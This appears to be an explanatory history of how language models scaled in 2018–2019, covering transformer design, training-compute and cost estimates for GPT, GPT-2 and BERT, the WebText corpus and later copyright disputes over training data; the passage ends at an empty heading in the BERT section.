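# Scaling up language models in 2018 and 2019: chips, data centres, web text and capital

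## What training a language model took in 2018

A language model is a program that predicts missing or following words in text. Researchers train one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a large collection of writing. Between June 2018 and the end of 2019, the largest published language models grew from about a hundred million parameters to about ten billion. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, trained some of the best known, as did Google and the chip maker Nvidia. All of these models used the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017, but the amount of computing, text and money used for each model grew.

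### Predicting the next word

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used 96 gigabytes of web text containing 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Their vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens.

At each position in a text the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that did come next gives the probability of the whole text:

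p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perfect prediction has a loss of zero, and a model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, which is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexities are comparable only when the text is split into the same units, because splitting it into smaller pieces than whole words means more predictions, each of them easier.

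Training repeats the same cycle hundreds of thousands of times. The computer runs some text through the model (the forward pass) and works out the loss. It then goes back through the model (the backward pass) to find how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

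Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model trains on unlabelled text. In the short fine-tuning stage that follows, the same model trains further on labelled examples of one task, such as 25,000 film reviews marked positive or negative.

### Why the transformer suited the chips

Until 2017 most language systems were recurrent networks, and the most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network moves through a text in order and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each word to the next. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that each state depends on the one before it, so the computer must calculate them one after another, and training time grows with the length of the text. Accelerators, the chips that do this arithmetic (Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), are fast because they do thousands of operations at once, so a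 long chain of dependent steps leaves much of their capacity unused. Engineers can process many texts side by side, but the chip's memory limits how many.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their transformer relies on attention, which compares every word in a passage directly with every other. Uszkoreit (2017), one of the designers, illustrated this in *Transformer* with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process each word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank is meant. The transformer scores the relevance of every word to "bank", then builds a new representation of "bank" as an average of all the words, weighted by those scores. It does this for all positions at once. Because this procedure ignores word order, the designers added a signal to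 each word that marks its position.

When a transformer is trained to predict the next word, a mask prevents each position from using later ones, so a single pass over 512 tokens gives 512 training predictions in parallel. When it generates text, it still produces one token at a time, because each new token depends on the last.

The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that it is still faster than recurrence when the passage has fewer tokens than each token's representation has numbers (512 in their smaller model), which was normally true of single sentences. They tested the design on translation. Their larger model, with 213 million parameters, trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. It beat the best earlier English-to-German system, which combined several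 networks, and used less than a third as much training compute by the paper's estimates. The smaller model had 65 million parameters and took twelve hours to train.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a transformer a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. Kaplan and colleagues explain the factor of six. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or about four, because it computes derivatives for both the parameters and the values passed between layers.

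The estimate ignores the comparisons between words, which by the same paper's formula add only about 5% for a passage of 1,024 tokens in a model with 1,600 numbers per token. Researchers differ over what to count as N. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, while the later "Chinchilla" study included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses the rule, with N as the number of parameters active for each token.

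Training a hypothetical model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A chip that sustains 10¹³ operations a second would finish in 600,000 seconds, just under a week. If both the model and the text were ten times larger, training would take a hundred times as much compute, and the same chip would need almost two years. Finishing in a week would require a hundred such chips working together.

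Because FLOP counts are unwieldy, OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) compares it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. Training the invented model takes about 0.07 petaflop/s-days.

No chip sustains its rated peak speed during a training run, because its arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines a stricter version that counts only the operations the model itself requires. In 2018 OpenAI typically assumed 33% for GPUs when it had no better information. Utilisation can still be low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% when the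 slow periods after restarts are included in the average.

Published compute figures for the same run also differ because they assume different utilisation. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of chips and by 9.5 × 10¹² operations a second for each P100, which gave 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.27 petaflop/s-days, for their larger model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* lists the transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly a third of that. This is probably because the first estimate used a speed close to the P100's peak, while OpenAI applied its usual 33% utilisation. At that rate, the invented model would occupy one P100 for about three weeks instead of one week.

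OpenAI made these estimates for a survey of well-known training runs, and found that their compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Where possible, it counted operations directly, using the same two and three that multiply to give the factor of six. Otherwise it estimated compute from the number of chips, the days of training and an assumed utilisation. For Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation system from 2014, the two methods gave 0.085 and 0.093 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and historical compute figures are generally about that reliable.

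### One run and the research behind it

The formula gives the cost of a single successful run. Before that run, researchers try other designs, search for good settings and lose work to crashes, and papers seldom report the cost of this work. The three and a half days of training in the transformer paper, for example, do not include the "countless model variants" that its contribution note credits one author with tuning and evaluating.

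*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) draws on full records for one project, a 2018 system that analyses the grammar of sentences and who does what to whom in them. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, which cost between $52 and $175 at cloud prices. Tuning it for a new dataset would take about 24 runs and cost $1,238 to $4,205. The whole project ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days and used 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running day and night. At cloud prices that cost $103,000 to $350,000, about 2,000 times as much as training the final model once.

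That ratio does not apply to very large models, because nobody can afford thousands of full-size attempts and most experiments have to be smaller than the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate for the research institute Epoch AI that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, their estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%. These figures are rough because they rely on assumed utilisation and chip prices, but all three imply that total spending was several times the cost of the final runs. A competitor who learns from the leader which ideas work can skip much of the searching, as Denain and Wu point out, so the low cost of a copy is poor evidence that the original was cheap to develop.

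### Language systems in early 2018

Most language systems of the time were small. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that many earlier approaches trained fairly small models from scratch on a single GPU. Each task, such as answering questions or sorting reviews, had its own design and labelled data. Pre-training was mostly limited to word vectors, ready-made lists of numbers, one for each word, that a new system could load into its first layer. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, so "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money.

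In early 2018, Peters, Neumann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They pre-trained a pair of two-layer LSTM language models on about 30 million sentences, one reading forwards and the other backwards. They then froze the parameters and passed the models' internal states, which change with the sentence around a word, to existing systems as additional input. Adding ELMo set new records on all six tasks they tried and cut errors by between 6% and 25% compared with the same systems without it. In question answering, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100.

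ELMo was cheap to train. According to Strubell and colleagues, it took two weeks on three GTX 1080 GPUs, a chip sold for video games, and the same time in the cloud would have cost between $433 and $1,472. Peters and colleagues halved the dimensions of the best existing language model to keep the computing manageable for the systems that would use ELMo, and accepted a worse perplexity of 39.7, compared with 30.0 for the full-sized model.

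ELMo still needed a separate system for each task. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) removed that need. Its method, ULMFiT, pre-trained a three-layer LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued training it on text from the target task, then added a small classifier and trained the whole model on labelled examples. Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models had often failed, because fine-tuning erased what the model had learned in pre-training or overfitted it to the few labelled examples. To prevent this, Howard and Ruder used different learning rates for different layers and added layers to the training one at a time, starting with the last. ULMFiT beat the previous best systems on six classification datasets and cut errors by 18% to 24% on most of them. On film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples matched a model trained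 from scratch on 1,000. When it was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled examples.

By the spring of 2018, experiments with recurrent models small enough for a university group to afford had given good evidence that pre-training on unlabelled text helps. Howard and Ruder expected better language models and more varied text to help further, but did not test this. Neither paper used a transformer.

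Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, name compute, data and algorithmic advances as the basic factors behind progress in machine learning. In practice, a laboratory that wanted to train a much larger model in 2018 needed chips, text, engineering and money, and all four can be traced through the cases from GPT to T5. Chips determine how fast the 6ND operations are done. Increasing D requires more text, unless the model trains on the same text many times. Engineering determines how many chips can work on one model and how close they get to their peak speed. Money pays for the other three, including their use in runs that never appear in a paper.

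## From GPT to GPT-2: more than ten times the parameters and the text

OpenAI released GPT, its first transformer language model, in June 2018 and GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and trained on more than ten times the text.

| | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
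| Date | June 2018 | February 2019 |
| Authors | Radford, Narasimhan, Salimans, Sutskever | Radford, Wu, Child, Luan, Amodei, Sutskever |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1,542 million |
| Layers | 12 | 48 |
| Context length | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Corpus | BooksCorpus: over 7,000 books, about 5 GB | WebText: about 8 million web pages, 40 GB |
| Hardware | 8 Nvidia GPUs | 32 Google Cloud TPU v3 devices, or 128 chips (second-hand) |
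| Training time | 1 month | 1 week (second-hand) |
| Training compute | 0.96 petaflop/s-days | roughly 14 to 31 petaflop/s-days (estimate) |
| Cost at cloud prices | $2,500 to $8,400 (estimate) | $12,900 to $43,000 (estimate) |

The claim about the text is a little generous by OpenAI's own round figures, since 40 GB is eight times 5 GB.

### GPT: one model for twelve tasks

GPT combined the transformer with the idea of pre-training a language model and then fine-tuning all of it. Other researchers had already published both ideas, and Howard and Ruder had done the second with an LSTM in ULMFiT. OpenAI presented GPT as an extension of ULMFiT and of a 2015 paper by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, who had pre-trained LSTMs to classify documents. It was still unclear whether one pre-trained model could handle very different tasks without a new design for each.

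In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues turned every task into a single sequence of tokens. For entailment tasks, which test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two sentences with a separator token. For multiple-choice questions, they joined the passage and question to each possible answer, had the model score each version, and converted the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning added only a small output layer and vectors for the new separators, and three passes over the labelled examples were usually enough. During fine-tuning, they also kept training the model on next-word prediction, at half weight, because they found that this helped it learn faster and generalise better.

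Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pre-trained GPT on BooksCorpus, which researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT had collected in 2015 from Smashwords, a site where writers publish their own e-books. The GPT paper describes it as over 7,000 unique unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. Radford and his colleagues chose it for its long stretches of continuous prose. The corpus used to train ELMo was about as large, but its compilers had shuffled the sentences, so a model could not learn from it how one paragraph leads to the next.

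GPT set new records on 9 of the 12 datasets OpenAI tested it on. Its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story was 86.5%, up from the previous best of 77.6%. On English exams written for Chinese schools it scored 59.0%, where a combination of nine models had reached 53.3%. Other gains were small, such as a rise from 89.3% to 89.9% on one large entailment dataset. GPT did not beat the previous best on film-review sentiment, on one of the paraphrase tests, or on an entailment dataset with only 2,490 examples, where it scored 56.0% against an earlier 61.7%. OpenAI reported very little tuning and used identical settings for most of the results.

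Pre-training had taught the model more than word meanings. When the researchers copied only some of the pre-trained layers into the model before fine-tuning, each additional layer improved the results, with a total gain of up to 9% on the entailment dataset MultiNLI.

### Checking OpenAI's compute figure

OpenAI published its estimate of GPT's training compute as a sum:

8 GPUs × 30 days × 12 trillion operations a second × 0.33 utilisation ≈ 0.96 petaflop/s-days

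The post calls the chips "P600" GPUs, probably a typo for Nvidia's P6000, whose speed matches the figure of 12 trillion operations per second. The utilisation figure is the laboratory's usual assumption rather than a measurement, so the result is worth checking against the 6ND rule.

A model's design determines its number of parameters, N. Each layer of a transformer like GPT has about 12d² parameters, where d is how many numbers represent each token. Attention accounts for 4d² and the rest of the layer for 8d². GPT has 12 layers and d = 768, which gives 85 million parameters. The table that turns its vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens into vectors adds 31 million, for a total close to the published 117 million.

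The number of tokens, D, takes more guesswork. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained for 100 passes over BooksCorpus, but did not give its length in tokens. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used had about 4.2 bytes per token. At that ratio 5 GB is 1.2 billion tokens, and 100 passes make 120 billion:

6 × (1.17 × 10⁸) × (1.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ≈ 0.97 petaflop/s-days

The two estimates agree more closely than their inputs justify. Leaving the token table out of N, as Kaplan and colleagues would have done, lowers the result to 0.70, and the corpus size is a rounded figure. Still, the estimates have almost nothing in common and are within about 30% of each other, so OpenAI's figure is probably sound.

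GPT's final training run took a month on eight GPUs, or 5,760 GPU-hours. Strubell and colleagues priced Nvidia's P100, a data-centre chip of the same generation, at $0.43 an hour if the cloud provider could take the machine back at any moment and $1.46 if it could not. At those prices, the run would have cost between about $2,500 and $8,400. OpenAI called this step expensive, which it was for language research in 2018, but a well-funded university group could have paid for it.

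OpenAI saw more compute and more text as an obvious way to improve GPT, since it had used only a single machine and a few thousand books, and better next-word prediction had gone together with better results on the tasks. The researchers had also noticed that GPT could do some tasks before any fine-tuning. To sort film reviews, they added the word "very" after a sentence and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This was right about 80% of the time.

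### Learning tasks from ordinary text

Radford, Wu and colleagues investigated that observation with GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they skipped fine-tuning and tested the model straight after pre-training, a condition known as zero-shot.

Radford, Wu and colleagues reasoned that a system for one task has to learn the probability of an output given an input, p(output | input), while a system for many tasks must also take the task into account, p(output | input, task). Earlier researchers had built the choice of task into the design of the network, but words can express it too. For example, an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version can all be written as one sequence of text. The web already contains such sequences, written by people who weren't trying to train a machine. The paper quotes several from the training data, including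 one in which someone says "I hate the word 'perfume,'" and adds that it sounds better in French, as "parfum". A model that predicts that last word well has learned a little translation. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way, because doing so improves its predictions.

GPT-2's design differed little from GPT's. OpenAI moved a step called layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and reduced the starting values of some parameters to suit a deeper network. It also doubled the context to 1,024 tokens and raised the batch size, the number of sequences used for each update of the parameters, from 64 to 512.

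The researchers also rebuilt the vocabulary, starting with the 256 possible bytes and using a program to merge frequent neighbours into longer tokens. Without restrictions, the program used up places in the vocabulary on near-duplicates such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the researchers barred it from joining letters to punctuation. The resulting 50,257 tokens can represent any string of characters, so the researchers could test GPT-2 on other people's datasets regardless of how the text had been prepared.

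This vocabulary probably also explains an error in the model sizes. OpenAI later announced that the three smaller versions of GPT-2 have 124, 355 and 774 million parameters, not the 117, 345 and 762 million it first reported. Counting the parameters with GPT's vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens and its context length gives the mistaken figures. The largest model's published count of 1,542 million has the same error. The correct count, using GPT-2's own vocabulary and context length, is about 1,558 million. The models are still usually called by their originally published sizes.

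### WebText: a filter that nobody had to pay for

The model needed varied as well as plentiful text to pick up tasks from examples in it. Most earlier language models had trained on one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. The obvious source was Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the archive away. The archive held far more text than any language model had used, but much of it was junk. Trinh and Le had used it the year before for work on common-sense reasoning and found many documents "whose content are mostly unintelligible". Radford, Wu and colleagues saw the same in their own first experiments.

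Trinh and Le had avoided the problem by keeping only the documents most similar to their target test. This did not suit the GPT-2 researchers, who wanted to avoid assumptions about which tasks would come up. The GPT-2 paper said that paying people to pick out the good pages from a crawl would be "exceptionally expensive".

Radford, Wu and colleagues found pages through Reddit, a discussion site where users post links and vote them up or down, giving each a score called karma. They collected every outside link that had received at least 3 karma, reasoning that a few people had found the page interesting, useful or at least funny. The rule doesn't measure accuracy, and it favours whatever Reddit's users like to read.

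GPT-2's training dataset, WebText, began with 45 million links. The researchers extracted the text from the pages, dropped links posted after December 2017, removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest with simple rules. They also removed non-English pages, as well as Wikipedia, because many test datasets draw on it. This left slightly over 8 million documents, totalling 40 GB of text. The average document was therefore about 5,000 bytes, or some 1,200 tokens, a little more than GPT-2 could process at once.

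Reddit users' votes replaced a good deal of labour. Spending one minute on each of the 45 million links would have taken 750,000 hours. At $10 an hour, that work would have cost $7.5 million, more than 170 times the highest estimate of the cost of GPT-2's training run. The total would be higher still if it included the links that users had seen and passed over.

### Four sizes trained on the same text

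GPT and GPT-2 differ in size, text, vocabulary and context length, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered. Radford, Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment by training four models of different sizes on WebText. None of the four was trained on the tests' own training data. Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

| Test | Previous record | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1,542M |
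|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy (%) | 59.23 | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns (%) | 85.7 | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 |
| Children's Book Test, names (%) | 82.3 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.05 |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
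| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, using passages chosen so that a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to do so. Perplexity on LAMBADA fell from 35.1 for the smallest model to 8.6 for the largest. GPT-2 set records on 7 of the 8 datasets, which include two character-prediction tests not shown in the table.

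Model size mattered more on some benchmarks than on others. Even the smallest model beat the previous records on WikiText-2 and the Children's Book Test, probably largely because the text in WebText was so varied. On Penn Treebank only the two largest models beat the old record, and on WikiText-103 only the largest did. None of the models beat the record on One Billion Word, the shuffled corpus that ELMo had trained on. Its isolated sentences give a model no earlier context to use, and the record-holding system had been trained on that same large corpus.

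Radford, Wu and colleagues described the improvement with size as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the parameters gives about the same gain. Their figures support this only loosely. On LAMBADA, accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling between the two smallest models but by only 3 between the two largest. On WikiText-103, the loss fell by about 0.23 per doubling in both of those steps but by only 0.16 between the middle two models. Four models are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

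GPT-2 at first predicted 52.66% of the final words in the LAMBADA test correctly. It often chose a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. A filter that ruled out very common words such as "the" raised the score to 63.24%. OpenAI put human accuracy on this test above 95%.

WebText, the 8 million web pages used to train GPT-2, may have contained the answers to some tests. To measure this, the researchers searched it for every run of eight words in the test sets. On average, 3.2% of these runs appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% in the tests' own training sets. When they dropped every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, GPT-2's perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 8.7. They concluded that overlap had given GPT-2 a small but consistent advantage, but this advantage is far too small to explain its record scores.

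All four models underfitted WebText, meaning they had not yet learned all they could from it. Each model predicted pages it had never seen about as well as pages it had trained on, and longer training was still improving predictions on the unseen pages. Neither the text nor the method had reached its limit at 1.5 billion parameters, so a still larger model might have been worth training.

### Reading, summaries, translation and facts

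All of these scores measure how well GPT-2 predicted words, which is what it was trained to do. The evidence for the bolder claim, that it had also learned other tasks, was mixed.

GPT-2 did best on reading comprehension. In CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage, the researchers gave GPT-2 the passage, the conversation so far and "A:", and took whatever it wrote next as its answer. It scored 55 on F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, each of which had trained on over 127,000 questions with answers. People score 89, and a fine-tuned system based on Google's BERT was already close to that. Some of GPT-2's success came from shortcuts, as it often answered "who" questions by simply giving a name from the passage.

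The researchers got GPT-2 to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each one. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online put it before a short version of a text. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on the standard measure of overlap with human summaries, and only 15.0 without the abbreviation, so the hint did prompt the model to do something like summarising. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2's summaries read well but confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

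GPT-2 translated poorly because the researchers had removed foreign-language pages from WebText. Only about 10 MB of French remained, some 500 times less than other systems used to learn translation without paired examples. On BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a person, GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, where its command of English helped, while the best system trained without paired examples scored 33.5. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all.

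GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, more than four times the rate of the smallest model, which got under 1%. Systems that could look up documents managed 30 to 50%. GPT-2 was more accurate when it was more confident, and 63.1% of its answers were right on the 1% of questions where its confidence was highest. Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right.

Radford, Wu and colleagues judged this performance "far from use-able" in practice. It was more encouraging as evidence about scale, because on several of these tasks only the largest model did better than trivial methods. But GPT-2 attracted most attention for the text it wrote. OpenAI found that about half of the model's samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, though it could also make errors such as describing fires burning under water. Citing the risk of misuse, OpenAI at first published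 only the smallest model and released the others in stages over the rest of 2019.

### Where the $43,000 comes from

OpenAI did not publish what GPT-2 cost to train. The figure most often repeated, about $43,000, is usually credited to Strubell and colleagues. Their table gives a range of $12,902 to $43,008 for "32 TPUv3 chips" running for 168 hours. According to a footnote, the hardware details and training time came from GPT-2's authors, through Reddit.

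The calculation is older than the paper by Strubell and colleagues. In the Hacker News thread *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, a reply to the user sharemywin quotes two earlier posts. One is a tweet that put the hardware at 256 of Google's Cloud TPU v3 at $8 an hour each, or $2,048 an hour in total. The tweet's ID number dates it to 14 February 2019, the day OpenAI announced the model. The other is a Reddit comment that corrects the number of TPUs to 32 and multiplies 32 by 24 hours, 7 days and $8 to get $43,000. That comment is the earliest traceable source of the calculation, which Strubell and colleagues put into the research literature.

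The 32 "chips" were probably 32 Cloud TPU v3 devices. Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) explained that $8 an hour then bought one device, which has four chips. Each chip has two cores. Synced also relayed a report in The Register that OpenAI had used 256 cores at $256 an hour. That matches 32 devices, which contain 128 chips and 256 cores and would have cost $43,008 for a week. Using 32 chips would have cost $64 an hour, or $10,752 for the week.

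The confusion was common. One widely shared estimate for XLNet, a model from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, used the price of a device for each chip and came to $245,000 instead of the correct $61,440. The confusion persisted in January 2026, when the researcher Andrej Karpathy gave GPT-2's hardware as 32 chips at $8 an hour each in a note reproduced by Willison (2026).

The hardware's speed provides a separate check. Google rated the four-chip device at 420 trillion operations a second. At full speed, 32 devices would perform 94 petaflop/s-days in a week, and 32 chips would perform 23.5. At the 33% utilisation that OpenAI usually assumes, the totals would be 31 and 7.8.

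How much arithmetic GPT-2 needed depends on how many times it went through WebText, which OpenAI did not disclose. At 4.2 bytes per token, 40 GB is about 9.5 billion tokens, so a single pass took

6 × (1.542 × 10⁹) × (9.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ≈ 1 petaflop/s-day

At 33% utilisation, 32 devices would have made about 31 passes over the text in a week, and 32 chips about 8. Neither figure is absurd, since GPT trained for 100 passes on its smaller corpus.

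In a later OpenAI study, Kaplan and colleagues used the same batch size as GPT-2 and trained most of their models for 250,000 updates. If GPT-2 was trained for as many, it processed 131 billion tokens and needed about 14 petaflop/s-days. That would mean a utilisation of 15% on 128 chips, which is low but believable for an early run on unfamiliar hardware, or 60% on 32 chips, almost twice what OpenAI normally assumed. This slightly favours devices over chips, but the number of updates is a guess, and the way the prices fit together is better evidence.

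If that guess is right, GPT-2 processed hardly more text in total than GPT, which had processed about 120 billion tokens. The increase in compute would then have come almost entirely from the larger model, and WebText would have replaced most of the repetition with new text.

GPT-2 needed between 15 and 33 times as much computation as GPT, but it cost only about five times as much at on-demand cloud prices, because a TPU v3 performed far more operations per dollar than the older GPUs.

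OpenAI may not have paid list prices. According to the tweet of February 2019, customers outside Google could rent the v3 only one device at a time, and its writer guessed that OpenAI had a special arrangement. The paper's acknowledgements name more than eight Google employees who helped with the training infrastructure, including Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers. Connor Leahy, who trained his own copy of GPT-2 later in 2019, paid nothing for his TPUs because Google lent them to him, as he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*.

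The $43,000 estimate doesn't cover the whole project. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, such estimates include only the compute of the final run. The three smaller models together have 79% as many parameters as the largest, so if each trained on as many tokens, the total would be about $77,000. The researchers also tuned each model's learning rate by hand, which takes more runs. One commenter on Hacker News suggested multiplying the price by 10 or 100 to allow for tuning, but nobody outside OpenAI has had the records to check.

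### What the text would cost now

The text cost even less. OpenAI paid to download and process it, but neither paper mentions a licence or a payment to any writer or publisher. Fortune (2024) reported that companies and academic researchers had long used online material in the same way. Radford, Wu and colleagues closed their paper by thanking everyone who had written the text, shared the links and voted for them, and estimated that many millions of people had taken part.

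Few publishers objected while the models were research projects, but that changed once OpenAI sold products built on their successors. On 27 December 2023 The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York (*Complaint*, 2023). The suit's two main charges, as the law firm Akin Gump summarised them in *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023), are that the companies trained GPT models on unauthorised copies of articles and that the models' parameters still contain "memorized" versions of them. OpenAI called the suit "without merit" and claims fair use, a rule in American law that permits some copying without consent, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original.

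WebText figures in the case, though the dispute is mainly about later products. According to eDiscovery Today's *NYT Complaint Allegations Questions* (2025), the Times alleges that its site was among the most frequent sources in WebText. It also alleges that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an enlarged version, WebText2, and on Common Crawl, both of which held many more of its pages. Other newspapers have also sued. In September 2026, The Seattle Times also named datasets derived from WebText and Common Crawl in *Seattle Times v. OpenAI* (2026), and accused the defendants of using bots to get past paywalls. Its complaint makes these allegations "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for claims a plaintiff expects to prove later.

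The New York case was still going on in the autumn of 2026. In its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), from June, The New York Times seeks billions of dollars in damages. Reporting on its own case, The New York Times (2026) said that the newspapers asked the court in July to penalise OpenAI. Their lawyers claimed that the company had misled the court for two years about whether it could search its training data for their articles. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the court dismissed some of the claims in August, and the plaintiffs withdrew a study after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had paid for it without saying so. OpenAI was still defending fair use in a post of 30 October 2026.

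In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement concerned copies from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled earlier that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the payment was more for how the company got the books than for how it used them. BooksCorpus came from a site where authors offered their books free, so using it might not create the same liability. But at $3,000 a book, its 7,000 titles would cost $21 million, thousands of times what GPT's computing cost.

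Licences have also become common. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024 that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon a year later, while its suit against OpenAI continued. Reddit now charges for access to its data, and before it went public in 2024 it disclosed data contracts worth $203 million in total. That May it agreed to license posts and comments to OpenAI from the users whose votes had selected the pages in WebText.

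## BERT: Google's training chips and Microsoft's six-month copy

Google researchers published BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) in October 2018, four months after GPT and four months before GPT-2. The larger of its two versions had 340 million parameters, about three times as many as GPT, and Google trained it for four days on chips the company had designed. Google released the code and the trained parameters, yet Microsoft took about six months to train a copy.

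### Predicting hidden words

GPT works from left to right, so its representation of a word depends only on the words before it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that this suits many tasks badly. In question answering, for instance, the words after a phrase often show whether it is the answer. But a model that learns by predicting the next word can't simply look in both directions, because after a few layers information about each word would leak back to its own position through its neighbours, and the model could copy the word instead of predicting it.

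Devlin and colleagues got round this by hiding some of the words. Their program picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides, as in a gap-filling exercise. The program usually replaces a chosen token with a mask symbol. That symbol never occurs in fine-tuning text, so the program also swaps 10% of the chosen tokens for random ones, which might turn "my dog is hairy" into "my dog is apple", and leaves another 10% unchanged. Because any word might have been changed, the model has to form a useful representation of all of them.

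BERT makes fewer predictions per passage than GPT, because it predicts only 15% of the tokens while GPT predicts every one. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT needed slightly more updates to converge, but its accuracy on the entailment dataset MultiNLI overtook that of a left-to-right model almost immediately. They also trained BERT to judge whether one stretch of text followed another or came from elsewhere in the corpus.

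Google trained BERT on BooksCorpus, the collection of novels also used for GPT, and on English Wikipedia without its lists and tables. The books supplied 800 million words and Wikipedia 2.5 billion, so BERT had about four times as much text as GPT.

### What BERT gained over GPT

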